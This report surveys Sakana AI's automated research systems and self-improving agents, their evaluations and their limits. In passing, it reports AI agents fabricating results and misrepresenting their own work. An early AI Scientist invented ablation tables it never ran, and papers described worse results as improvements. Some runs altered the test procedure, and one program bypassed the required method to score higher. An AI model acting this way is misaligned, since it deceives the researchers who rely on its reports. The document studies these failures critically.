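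Lu and colleagues tried four language models on templates for three areas of machine learning. They put the cost at about $10 to $15 per paper, but it varied widely between models. This table combines the results from all three templates. The AI reviewer scored the papers out of 10. Human reviewers give papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, an average of about 6.

| Language model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments completed | Papers | Average score | Cost per paper |
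|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 3.8 | $9 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 3.3 | $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 3.2 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 2.2 | $5 |

The highest score was a 6, for a paper by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Based on that score, the researchers said the system can produce papers above the acceptance threshold of a top conference. Most of the papers scored far below that threshold.

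The researchers examined one paper in detail. It proposed splitting a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, into one branch for the overall shape and one for the details. On a test with points that form a dinosaur, this cut the error by 12.8%, and the main results in the paper matched the experiment's logs exactly. But because of a coding mistake, the detail branch never received the enlarged input it was supposed to use. The paper also named the wrong graphics chips and described a rise in the error on another test, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement".

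The AI reviewer gave this paper a 5 and recommended rejecting it, but only partly noticed the real problems. Lu and colleagues compared the system to a beginner in machine learning who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it works. They advised readers to treat its papers as hints about what might be worth trying.

An early version of The AI Scientist once made up a whole table of ablation results because its prompt required ablations that it hadn't run. The researchers then told it to report only results it had observed. Outsiders soon found that this didn't fully solve the problem.

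### What an outside test found

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested version 1 with GPT-4o in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*. They asked it to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. A computer science student spent about 15 hours writing the template. The researchers gave the system two sample ideas, and it came up with ten more.

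Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Similarly, in the developers' tests, GPT-4o completed experiments for only about half of the ideas it had classified as novel. Beel and colleagues might have had better results with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote the best papers in those tests.

The AI Scientist labeled all twelve ideas novel, including several well-known techniques. One of the sample ideas was e-fold cross-validation, a way to save energy by testing a model fewer times. Beel's group had already published papers on it, and the database that the system searched contained work with exactly that name, but the system didn't cite any of it.

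In the experiment on this idea, The AI Scientist was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one every time, and it didn't rerun the standard method for comparison. It then reported that e-fold cross-validation gave better results than the standard method, which Beel and colleagues called impossible because the technique can only save energy. In another experiment, training time fell from 116 seconds to 115 while memory use went up, and the paper presented this as a success.

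The seven completed papers cited a median of five works. Only five of the 34 citations were to work from 2020 or later. Four papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had problems such as missing figures or the placeholder text "Conclusions Here". The researchers compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. They were still impressed that a complete paper cost about $6 and took three and a half hours of human work.

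They also tried the AI reviewer, which rejected all seven papers but overlooked the most serious flaws. When they gave it ten papers by people, half of which had been accepted for publication, it rejected nine and accepted one that human reviewers had rejected.

This test covered only one topic, one template and one small dataset, but another test by Beel's research group had similar results. *AI Scientist in Practice* (2025) looked at five papers, each with four to seven citations, all to work from before 2019. Successive edits to the code often changed less than 1% of it, so the experiments stayed close to the template.

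### Version 2 searches a tree of experiments

Sakana AI had already released version 2 when the journal *SIGIR Forum* published Beel and colleagues' evaluation in June 2025. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that no longer needs a template. It starts from a broad topic, writes something like a short grant proposal and searches the literature while still developing the idea. It then writes its code from scratch and usually downloads public datasets for its experiments.

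Version 1 had worked in a straight line, with each experiment building on the last. Version 2 keeps a tree of experiments, so it can return to an earlier one and continue in a different direction. The work has four stages:

1. Get a simple version of the experiment to run.
2. Tune its settings and try it on at least two datasets.
3. Carry out the main experiments.
4. Run ablations.

In each stage, the system picks several earlier experiments and extends them at the same time. Sometimes it picks one that crashed and tries to repair it. Otherwise, a language model chooses a promising one to improve, based on its results and charts. A model that can read images checks every chart, and the experiment counts as faulty if a label is missing or the chart is misleading. At the end of each stage, a language model selects the best experiment as the starting point for the next. The system also repeats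 selected experiments with different random starting values to see how much the results vary.

One run studied how to stop image-recognition networks from taking shortcuts. The system made handwritten digits in which colour revealed the answer, then tested whether slowing part of the learning would make the network rely on their shapes. In later experiments, it fixed a crash, corrected unbalanced data and added photographs of faces and birds. Aider's five experiments in a row would have left little room for so many corrections.

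These changes addressed several of Beel and colleagues' complaints. A failed experiment no longer had to end a project, and the system could repeat its measurements and see its own figures. Yamada and colleagues still found inaccurate citations. Version 2 also relies on the same database to check whether an idea is new. Searching it earlier may help, but Beel and colleagues did not evaluate version 2, so it is unclear whether version 2 would have recognized e-fold cross-validation.

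### Three papers for a workshop

The researchers tested version 2 at a workshop of the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the three leading conferences in machine learning. Workshops take place alongside the main conference and mostly present early results. This one, called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", asked for papers on ideas that had unexpectedly failed. It accepted 70% of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32%.

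The system generated about twenty ideas from the workshop's description. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for practical uses in fields such as farming and health, which produced about twenty more. They chose three ideas from the two batches and had the system carry out each one several times. They picked the best finished paper for each idea after checking that the code worked and matched the idea. They did not change the text, code or results.

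The workshop received 43 papers, including these three. Its reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment* lists the scores:

| Topic of the paper | Reviewers' scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Helping networks handle new combinations of familiar parts | 6, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
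| Detecting crop pests in photographs | 3, 7, 4 | 4.67 |
| How wrong labels affect a network's confidence | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 |

The average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold and put the paper in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The researchers then withdrew it. They had agreed with the organisers beforehand to withdraw any AI-written paper that passed, because scientists had not yet decided whether such papers should be published alongside human work.

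Because of the withdrawal, the organisers never made the final decision that normally follows the reviews. Sakana AI acknowledged in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) that the organisers could in theory still have rejected the paper. The organisers later said that they would very probably have accepted it.

This was an achievement for a system that had chosen the question, run the experiments and written every word. But at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions, at least one of three ordinary papers would get in about 97% of the time, and on average two would. One of The AI Scientist's three papers got in, after people had chosen from about forty ideas and several attempts at each. Yamada and colleagues wrote that they wanted to see whether the system could produce even one successful paper, and that they had not measured how often it does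 so.

### The paper that passed

The successful paper was about arithmetic. A network that has learned to solve many short calculations should also be able to solve new ones made from the same numbers and symbols. The AI Scientist added a training penalty that discouraged big changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The hypothesis was that this would help with new calculations, but the penalty made no significant difference and sometimes interfered with learning, which was a suitable result for this workshop.

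The researchers checked the code and found that about 57% of the test data might overlap with the training data. This is a serious problem for a paper that tests networks on new calculations, because a network can do well on ones it has already seen by memorizing them. The paper also described one of its own charts incorrectly, and its claim about two of the networks contradicted another chart.

The paper also described its method confusingly. The penalty applied to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each symbol as it enters the network, but readers could think it applied to the hidden state, the network's running memory. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 described the penalty as applying to the hidden state. Another reviewer gave the paper a 6 but chose a confidence level that meant they had quite likely not understood central parts of it.

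The original plan included translation, standard language tests and a comparison with other methods, but the finished paper had only short, artificial arithmetic problems. It also credited the LSTM, the type of network it used, to a 2016 textbook, although Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had introduced it in 1997.

Papers by people also contain mistakes like these, and workshop reviewers can't be expected to go through all the code. Yamada and colleagues still considered the paper technically sound and just good enough for the workshop. But the scores are weak evidence that the experiments were right, since finding the overlap required inspecting the code. In a workshop talk, also called *The AI Scientist-v2*, the researchers acknowledged that checking the system's output takes a lot of time.

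### How reliable is the AI reviewer?

In March 2026, *Nature* published *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which covers both versions of The AI Scientist. The article adds a more thorough test of the AI reviewer and uses it to compare papers by different language models. The new reviewer, which runs on OpenAI's o4-mini, writes five separate reviews of a paper based on the NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them into one decision, as a senior reviewer would.

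The researchers compared its decisions with ICLR's real ones on 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025, which o4-mini could not have seen in training. Their human benchmark was how often reviewers agreed with each other in a 2021 experiment, in which NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two independent committees.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects. Flipping a coin gives about 50%.

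| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| AI reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| AI reviewer, 2025 papers | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Sakana AI concluded that the AI reviewer "matches human performance". Its balanced accuracy does, but each human committee erred by rejecting many papers that the other accepted, while the AI reviewer errs by accepting about half of the papers that ICLR rejected. Accepting bad papers is probably the more harmful mistake when a system can produce them for a few dollars each.

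ICLR had accepted about 44% of the papers in the 2025 set, and about 56% of those that the AI reviewer accepted. The AI reviewer's approval therefore makes it somewhat more likely that a paper is good enough, but leaves a lot of doubt.

The AI reviewer had a higher F1 score than the human committees on the 2025 papers, 0.67 compared with 0.49. The F1 score combines the share of accepted papers that a reviewer finds with the share of its own acceptances that are correct. But it favours generous reviewers, especially when many of the papers are good. A reviewer that accepted every paper in the 2025 set would have scored about 0.61.

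The comparison has other limits. Lu and colleagues pointed out that the human and AI figures come from different conferences with different papers. The test also used papers submitted to a real conference, presumably almost all written by people, while the reviewer here judges papers written by an AI. AI-written papers may contain invented results or faulty code behind convincing text, and the reviewer reads only the paper.

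### Do better models write better papers?

The researchers ran The AI Scientist with a series of language models, from GPT-4 to models released in 2025. The AI reviewer tended to give higher scores to papers by newer models, and a model's release date explained about half of the variation in scores. The average paper from the most recent models came close to the standard for a workshop, according to the AI reviewer.

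Sakana AI called this a "clear scaling law", which is generous. Scaling laws usually describe how performance changes with something measurable, such as compute or the amount of training data, while a release date reflects many changes at once. Each average in the comparison also came from only three or six papers.

The AI reviewer's random errors matter less here than they would for a single paper because they partly cancel out in an average, but a consistent bias would remain. If the reviewer gives polished writing higher scores, newer models will score higher even when their experiments are no better. Having people check the code of papers by older and newer models would help show whether the experiments improved or only the writing.

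Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of more computing. Scores rose when version 2 could run more experiments for each paper, up to about 30, but they stayed between roughly 3 and 4 out of 10, so more searching alone did not bring the papers near the standard of a main conference. Lu and colleagues listed the remaining problems as underdeveloped ideas, wrongly implemented methods, weak experiments, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Beel and colleagues had listed several of these a year earlier.

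A later comparison, *MLReplicate* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It collected 37 papers from several automated research systems, including both versions of The AI Scientist, and three other AI reviewers accepted ten of them. Version 2's papers needed only minor formatting fixes, a clear improvement on missing figures and "Conclusions Here". But no system averaged more than 2 out of 4 on the benchmark's ratings of different aspects of the research.

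## What can The Agentic Scientist do that earlier versions could not?

In October 2026, Sakana AI researchers published The Agentic Scientist, the third version of The AI Scientist. Papers by the earlier versions often contained wrong numbers or experiments that didn't match the idea. The new system has agents check for both, and it can pursue several lines of research at once. Researchers used an early version of the new system to help produce a paper that a conference accepted as a talk. The finished system also improved a small language model's training program on its own, after people had set the task.

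### Planning and running experiments

*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti et al., 2026) describes a process that starts with a working program and an evaluator, which checks whether a changed program is valid and scores it. A second evaluator can test the winning program at the end. People can write the program and evaluators themselves or have agents draft them from a short description. In the second case, one agent designs the study, another reviews the design and a third writes the code. The software then tries out the code, and another agent checks that it fits the design and that the two evaluators use different data.

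Several workers then carry out the research, sharing a fixed total number of cycles. Each worker has its own folder and keeps its own best program. It starts each cycle by reading the shared memory, which includes short notes from the other workers on which directions look promising, and ends by adding its own notes. The system can also periodically archive the notes and start afresh, so that old conclusions don't bias new ideas.

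Version 2 had no such exchange between workers. By the definitions in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), it had only one agent, a manager that went through the four stages. Its other calls to language models had no lasting memory of their own and shared information only through the tree of experiments.

Each cycle of The Agentic Scientist uses two agents. The ideation agent reads the earlier results but is not allowed to run code. It writes a hypothesis that an experiment could disprove, a plan, and a rubric listing the conditions the research must meet. The execution agent then edits the program, runs the evaluator and checks the result against the rubric. Checking against a good rubric would probably have revealed the mistake in Beel and colleagues' test, where version 1 used one setting instead of four.

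But a program that fails the rubric still becomes the worker's new best, and the starting point for later cycles, if it is valid and scores higher than the previous best.

### From results to paper

The winning program may contain many changes, some of which do nothing. Agents therefore remove individual changes to see what each contributed, and compare the program with simpler methods. They can repeat these tests with different random starting values. Other agents study how the program behaves without altering it.

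A writing agent turns the results into a paper and a list that links each claim to the data behind it. Software checks the links, and in every round of revision a separate agent compares the paper's numbers and conclusions with the data. Lange and colleagues cite MLReplicate to show why these checks matter. When experts reviewed the ten AI-written papers that MLReplicate's AI reviewers had accepted, 59% of the experts' reviews reported invented or unsupported claims.

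The writing agent can cite only papers that a script has retrieved from a scientific database, usually 8 to 15 of them. This prevents invented references, but the agent can still cite a real paper for a claim that isn't in it.

A tool called AutoIllustrate draws the diagrams in an editable form. GPT-6 Astra compared its diagrams with ones made by people and gave it a score of 37.5, where 50 would mean equally good. The best version of PaperBanana, a rival tool, scored 25.0. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge, one version of PaperBanana scored 56.5 and AutoIllustrate scored 50.0, partly because Gemini missed small errors such as disconnected arrows.

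### A conference paper written with people

The conference paper is about Error Diffusion, a way of training neural networks that Isamu Kaneko published on a web page in 2000. It sends the output error directly to every layer, instead of passing it back one layer at a time as backpropagation does. It also follows Dale's principle from biology, that each neuron either excites or inhibits all the neurons it connects to. Kaneko designed it for questions with two possible answers.

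The Agentic Scientist extended it to more answers by assigning each unit in the network to one of them:

r(i) = i mod C

Here C is the number of possible answers, and unit i learns only from the error for answer r(i). If the task is to recognize the ten digits, units 13, 23 and 33 all learn from the error for the digit 3. The system also found three adjustments that made training more stable, such as starting with excitation stronger than inhibition.

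*Diffusing Blame* (Yamada, Grillotti et al., 2026) reported that the three adjustments raised accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 50.4% to 96.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, accuracy rose from 11.6%, hardly better than guessing, to 61.7%. A related method that ignores Dale's principle reached 97.6% on MNIST and 69.1% on CIFAR-10. Yamada and colleagues acknowledged that their CIFAR-10 result was far from competitive with standard training. It mainly shows that the old method can now learn harder tasks while still obeying Dale's principle.

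People chose the topic, the tests and the first rubrics. They also moved the best version to a new area, controlling simulated robots, and prepared the simulations. The system then adapted Error Diffusion to this task. The adapted method beat standard training on one robot and roughly matched it on another, but did worse on a third and in a game called Craftax.

The rubric's wording affected the results. When it didn't explicitly forbid backpropagation, the system produced a program that reached 96.9% accuracy on MNIST's validation set (data reserved for comparing programs) but didn't use Error Diffusion. With an explicit ban, the system implemented the method correctly and reached 97.6%. With a much stricter rubric, it searched more narrowly and reached 97.1%.

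Before submitting the paper, the researchers checked that the code tested the stated hypotheses and that the tables matched its output. They added statistical tests and corrected a claim that Error Diffusion did significantly better than standard training, when the two had performed about equally. They also removed several citations that didn't support the text and added missing ones, including Kaneko's original page.

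These revisions inserted words equal to 17.5% of the system's draft and deleted 10.7% of it. After the reviews, people made larger changes, inserting 32.8% and deleting 15.6%. Word counts are a poor measure of the human work's importance, because preparing the robot simulations added no text, and correcting the claim about standard training took only a few words but changed one of the paper's findings.

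The paper went to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. The three reviewers recommended a strong accept, a weak reject and a weak accept, and the conference accepted it as a talk. The second reviewer found the link to neuroscience interesting but thought the paper might suit a neural network conference better, and asked for clearer notation. The published version lists six human authors and discloses that they used AI to generate ideas, run experiments and refine hypotheses.

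The ALIFE paper is a more demanding test of quality than Version 2's workshop paper, but a weaker test of autonomy, because the workshop paper had no human edits. It shows that researchers can produce publishable work with the system. There was no comparison with an ordinary coding agent, so it is unknown whether they worked faster or better than they would have with one.

### Seventy projects without human steering

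Lange and colleagues then had the system work alone on five machine learning tasks that people had prepared by hand. They tried 14 pairings of a language model with a scaffold such as Codex or Claude Code. Each pairing spent 20 cycles on each task and wrote a paper, for a total of 70 projects. The AI reviewer from the *Nature* article scored the papers.

Newer language models tended to get higher scores, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Scaffolds mattered less, and none was consistently best. OpenCode, for example, came last with GPT-5.6-Sol but first with Claude Opus 5.

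Projects whose programs scored higher on the task also tended to get better reviews. When the researchers ranked the projects within each task, they found a moderate correlation of 0.44, so one ranking accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. The correlation was almost absent in one of the five tasks. It is weak evidence that the reviewer can recognize good research, because the papers contain the results and a reviewer that only rewarded big improvements would produce the same pattern.

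The best-reviewed papers show what a single score can hide:

- In a task on predicting from tables of data, balanced accuracy rose from 60.6% to 77.8%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 78.1% to 76.6%.
- A new sparse autoencoder, a tool for finding meaningful patterns inside a language model, had 29 to 54% less error than the standard ones. It took about 40 times as long to train, and did worse on a test of whether its patterns were useful.
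- A method for training other networks improved during development but was still close to guessing on one of the final tests.

The system's own later analyses brought out these weaknesses, and they would have been easy to miss in the search scores alone.

### Finding one fact in a long document

A language model normally has to reread a document to answer questions about it. Doc-to-LoRA, an earlier method by Sakana AI researchers, uses a second network to turn the document into a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for the language model. The model can then answer without rereading the document. For a long document, Doc-to-LoRA makes one adapter per section and combines them, but this can mix up facts from different sections.

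The Agentic Scientist received the Doc-to-LoRA paper and code and had 40 cycles to reduce this problem. Each test document contained one to four facts, each linking a name to a four-digit number, hidden in up to 65,536 tokens of other text. The model had to give the number for one name. Each attempt had three hours of training on one graphics chip.

| Approach | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Redesign the network that makes the adapters | 32% |
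| Add further training goals | 46% |
| Combine the adapters more carefully | 51.7% |
| Use the question to decide which adapter counts most | 90.8% |
| Also cut irrelevant text and keep each fact in one section | 98.0% |

The system concluded that the adapters were good enough and that the problem was choosing among them. The experiments support this well, because the first three approaches changed almost everything else and none got past 51.7%. Most versions had only one training run, and some runs failed completely, but luck is unlikely to explain a 46-point gap.

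The solution gives up part of Doc-to-LoRA's advantage, however, because it has to search the sections again for each question, while the original method could prepare the adapters before anyone asked one. The search also finds the right section more easily when the question contains the exact name than when it paraphrases the text. The AI reviewer raised both points and gave the paper a 6, a "weak accept".

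The result depended on the language model too. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol both came close to a perfect score, but DeepSeek V4 Pro stayed below 50%.

### An optimizer for simulated robots

Another task was to invent an evolution strategy, a method that tries random variations of a solution and moves towards the ones that work best. The established method CMA-ES also learns how much to vary each part of the solution. The Agentic Scientist wrote programs that used small neural networks to make some of these decisions. The evaluator trained the networks on mathematical functions with 2 to 10 variables, then tested each program on a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, whose controller had 704 variables.

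Each of the four pairings of model and scaffold found a program that outscored CMA-ES. The researchers chose the one by Claude Opus 5, which scored 1.191 on a scale where the robot's initial controller scores 0 and CMA-ES scores 1. The program's networks have only 364 weights in total and can at most double or halve the quantities they adjust.

In its own paper, the system then tested how much the networks contributed. With all their adjustments switched off, the program still scored 1.107, so more than half of its lead over CMA-ES came from the ordinary code. The robot improved sooner with the networks but did better by the end without them. This analysis is much more useful than version 1's, which described a rise in error as an improvement.

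Lange and colleagues next tried the full program on seven robot tasks that the system hadn't seen. The table shows average final scores from 16 runs, with standard errors. Higher scores are better.

| Task | CMA-ES | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,705 ± 20 | 3,449 ± 112 |
| Hopper | 1,464 ± 36 | 861 ± 40 |
| Humanoid | 4,369 ± 106 | 4,683 ± 187 |
| Reacher | −17.0 ± 0.9 | −9.2 ± 0.4 |
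| Walker2d | 1,700 ± 43 | 1,770 ± 43 |
| Fetch | 9.89 ± 0.11 | 9.90 ± 0.13 |
| UR5e | 16.20 ± 0.23 | 16.04 ± 0.18 |

The researchers wrote that it matched or exceeded CMA-ES on five of the seven tasks. Given the standard errors, it was clearly better only on Reacher and clearly worse on Hopper, so it is a reasonable alternative to CMA-ES rather than a replacement. It is now part of evosax, an open-source library of such methods.

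### Improving the training of a mathematics model

The study closest to AI improving AI was about training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small language model for mathematics. Sakana AI's loop would need The AI Scientist to do this kind of work on the company's own models. LLM-Squared had let GPT-4 change one formula, but The Agentic Scientist could change the whole training method.

The starting program used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each one a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

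advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the research, running in Claude Code. It had 50 cycles, and in each it could test one version of the program by training the model for up to two and a half hours on two H100 chips. The model trained on 6,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions. Each program's score came from a validation set of another 1,500 problems, and the final test used a further 500 that the system could not access during the search.

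The best programs combined several published techniques:

- GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 1% gets no further push once it reaches 1.2%. A technique from a method called DAPO raises the upper limit, so that promising but unlikely tokens can gain more.
- GRPO divides an answer's effect by its length, so each token in a long answer counts for less. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number instead.
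- GRPO compares the old and new probabilities of each token separately. GSPO makes one comparison for the whole answer, adjusted for length.

Some programs also skipped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong, penalized very long answers, or weakened the penalty for moving too far from the original model. The system tuned settings as well, such as those that control how fast the model learns.

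Validation accuracy rose from about 52.7% to as much as 71.9%. The researchers then took the best program from each run, retrained the model on the training and validation problems together, and gave it the final test. They did this five times per program. The original program averaged 47.8%, and the best of the new ones averaged 68.0%.

The gain is too large to be noise, and it was about as big on the final test as on the validation set, so the system had found more than tricks that work only on the validation problems. But 68.0% is the best result from several runs, and a typical run did worse. One of the best programs also used such aggressive settings that training sometimes broke down when the researchers repeated it.

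Lange and colleagues stated that the system had not rediscovered these techniques independently. It could search the web, and Claude's training data probably described them. The system chose among the techniques, wrote the code and found a combination that worked. That is a large part of an engineer's work on a language model, and here it replaced much trial and error by people. The result doesn't show that the system can invent a technique as useful as the ones it borrowed.

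### Why more workers did not always help

The researchers ran this study with one, two and four workers, three times each. Two workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four did no better than two. Lange and colleagues suggested that a larger group spends too many cycles on similar small improvements.

The fixed number of cycles probably matters too, because a single worker can build on its own results 50 times, while four workers get about 12 cycles each. Shared notes make up for some of this, but a worker can't read about an experiment that is still running. Four workers might do better with more cycles in total, or if each had to explore a different kind of idea, but the study didn't test either.

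To test what the shared memory contributed, the researchers ran two workers that could not read each other's notes. The workers progressed more slowly, and the weaker one fell further behind. But the best final scores were only slightly lower, and the difference was not statistically significant with three runs per version. The shared memory seems to save time more than it improves the final programs.

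The choice of language model had a larger effect. Kimi K3, running in the scaffold Pi, reached scores similar to Claude's sooner and at 75% lower cost, even after the researchers excluded programs that altered the test procedure. GPT-5.6-Sol made less progress because it never tuned the settings after changing the method. The instructions said not to tune settings, so it arguably followed them more faithfully than Claude did. This rule was probably meant to stop an agent from trying many settings within one cycle, but it wasn't clearly worded.

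### What still needs people

Setting up a task is still difficult. The drafting agents can handle a task as simple as circle packing, but they may fail on larger ones, including two of the five tasks in the 70 projects. Until this improves, people have to write the starting program and the evaluators for most serious research.

Unlike both earlier versions, The Agentic Scientist also has no step for searching the scientific literature while it develops its ideas. Its agents often search the web anyway, but the system searches the literature systematically only when it writes the paper. By then it may have worked for days on an idea that someone has already published. It also has no reliable way to turn the best published methods into working code for comparison, so a new program may beat its starting point and still perform worse than the state of the art.

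Lange and colleagues want people to inspect all results, even those that pass every check, because a rubric covers only the conditions that someone thought to include. Outside experts have reviewed only the ALIFE paper. The AI reviewer judged the others, and neither its scores nor the system's tests measure whether an idea is new. All the studies were in machine learning, where an experiment is a program that can run unattended, so they don't show how the system would perform in laboratory work or research on people.

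## Do any of these systems recursively improve themselves?

In most of the lab's projects, the system being improved is not the one making the improvements. For example, Claude did the research when The Agentic Scientist improved a small mathematics model, and was no better at research afterwards. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the clearest exception, since its agents became somewhat better at editing themselves. But neither it nor the later systems that build on it have shown gains that speed up from round to round.

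### What changes, and what stays fixed

The table below shows what each system changes, whether the change makes the system better at making the next one, and what people set in advance. The process of improvement gets better only if whatever makes the edits gets better. A better program usually gives the next edit a better starting point, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in the process.

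| System | What it changes | Better at the next change? | What people fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Squared | A formula for training chatbots | No, GPT-4 wrote every formula and stayed the same | GPT-4, the training setup, the tests |
| ShinkaEvolve | A program that the user supplies | Slightly, through advice it adds to its own prompts | The language models, the search rules, the evaluator |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own scaffold | Yes, in coding | The language models, the search rules, the benchmark |
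| ALE-Agent | A contest program and its own notes | Slightly, through the notes | The language models, the scaffold |
| Digital Red Queen | Programs that fight in Core War | No, GPT-4.1 mini stayed the same | The language model, the game, the search rules |
| The AI Scientist, versions 1 and 2 | Experiments and papers | Slightly, through results from the same project | The language models, the stages of the work |
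| The Agentic Scientist | Programs, including one that trains a model | Slightly, through shared notes | The language models, the agents' roles, usually the task |

The "yes" for the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its ablation, in which self-editing accounted for 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, and on a narrow definition of self-improvement. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* paper defines self-improvement as a coding task in which an agent changes its own code, and explicitly excludes the search that chooses the parent agents.

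LLM-Squared and The Agentic Scientist can change how a model learns, which the Darwin Gödel Machine can't. But in their published experiments, the newly trained model never took over the research. It would have done it badly, because a 7-billion-parameter chatbot is a much weaker researcher than GPT-4, and a small mathematics model is much weaker than Claude. To make the improvement recursive, the lab has to apply the improvements to a model that is already good at research.

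A Qwen model does complete a small self-improvement loop by designing and judging teamwork between agents, then training on the records. This is probably Sakana AI's own work. Yujin Tang, who wrote the paper, is also the first author of the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026), and Sakana AI published a post that autumn called "Recursive Self-Improvement through Collective Intelligence". Tang designed the method for open-ended tasks such as research, where even experts may be unable to judge the answers reliably and the model itself may be the best judge available. A model trained on the teamwork records beat one trained on a single agent's records, even though the second had 1.4 times as much text. However, a model with poor judgement could train itself on poor work and pass the fault on to the next round.

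### Why a loop need not accelerate

A system can improve itself and then stop. Suppose a programmer changes a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, so that it produces faster programs. The compiler is a program too, so the programmer can use it to compile its own source code, and it will then run faster. Compiling it again changes nothing, because the same source code now produces the same compiler.

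Whether a loop takes off depends on how the gain in one round compares with the gain in the round before. Here are three possibilities, all starting with an ability of 1 and a first gain of 10%:

| After round | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | Each gain is a tenth larger than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.78 |
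| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 | 4.36 |

With steady gains, ability after ten rounds is 1.1^10, or 2.59. With halving gains, it is 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, which levels off near 1.21 however long the loop runs. The rate of growth rises only in the last column.

There are good reasons to expect gains to shrink. An agent tends to fix its most obvious faults first, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent couldn't edit individual lines of a file. A frozen model limits what the agent can do, however good the scaffold becomes, and a better researcher can't make a two-hour experiment run faster. But one improvement can make several others possible, as a good debugging tool might.

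The first rounds give little evidence of which case applies. After two rounds, steady and halving gains differ by only about 5%, while the standard error of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best score is about 7% of that score. Benchmark scores also can't go above 100%, so even an accelerating system would appear to slow down as it approached that limit.

Researchers could get a better measurement by saving a copy of the improver from every round, then giving each copy the same starting program, budget and new tasks. If ability grew by 10% per round, the improver from round ten would achieve a gain 2.59 times as large as the original's. If growth started at 10% and halved each round, the gain would be 1.21 times as large. They would also have to repeat the whole run several times to rule out luck.

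### Judging agents by their descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's benchmark score, which the Darwin Gödel Machine relies on, is a poor guide to how well the agent will improve itself. On two coding benchmarks, the measures that the Darwin Gödel Machine and another earlier system use to choose parent agents had correlations of 0.27 to 0.44 with how well the parents' descendants eventually did. The researchers work at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia and include Schmidhuber, who later became Sakana AI's adviser.

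Their alternative counts the results of an agent and all its descendants, a group that biologists call a clade:

estimate = tasks the clade solved / tasks the clade attempted

Suppose agent A solves 10 of 20 tasks, but its children solve only 12 of 60. Agent B solves 8 of 20, and its children solve 33 of 60. A scores higher itself, but the estimate for its clade (the agent and its descendants) is 22/80, or 28%, while B's is 41/80, or 51%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses partly at random, but it will usually pick B as the next parent. The clade estimate's correlation with the descendants' later success was 0.78 on one benchmark and 0.63 on the other. A somewhat higher correlation was to be expected, since the estimate already includes the first descendants' results.

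The system also decides after every task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a whole batch of tasks, even if it fails the first nine.

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent scored 56.7%, while the two earlier methods reached 50.0% and 53.3%. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the test had 60 tasks, so the best agent solved 34 and the earlier methods solved 30 and 32. A lead of two tasks could easily be luck. The saving in computation is more impressive, because the search used 2.38 times fewer processor hours. When the stronger GPT-5 replaced GPT-5 mini, the best agent also matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on another version of SWE-bench.

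*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* also lists a later system that used a newer Qwen model and scored 78.3% on a 60-task set of the same name. These systems run on different language models, so the search methods may not be improving as fast as the scores.

Wang and colleagues weaken an assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they don't overturn the results of its ablation, which compared complete searches. People still supply the rule that picks parents in their system, and its agents run on frozen models.

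### Agents that edit the improvement procedure

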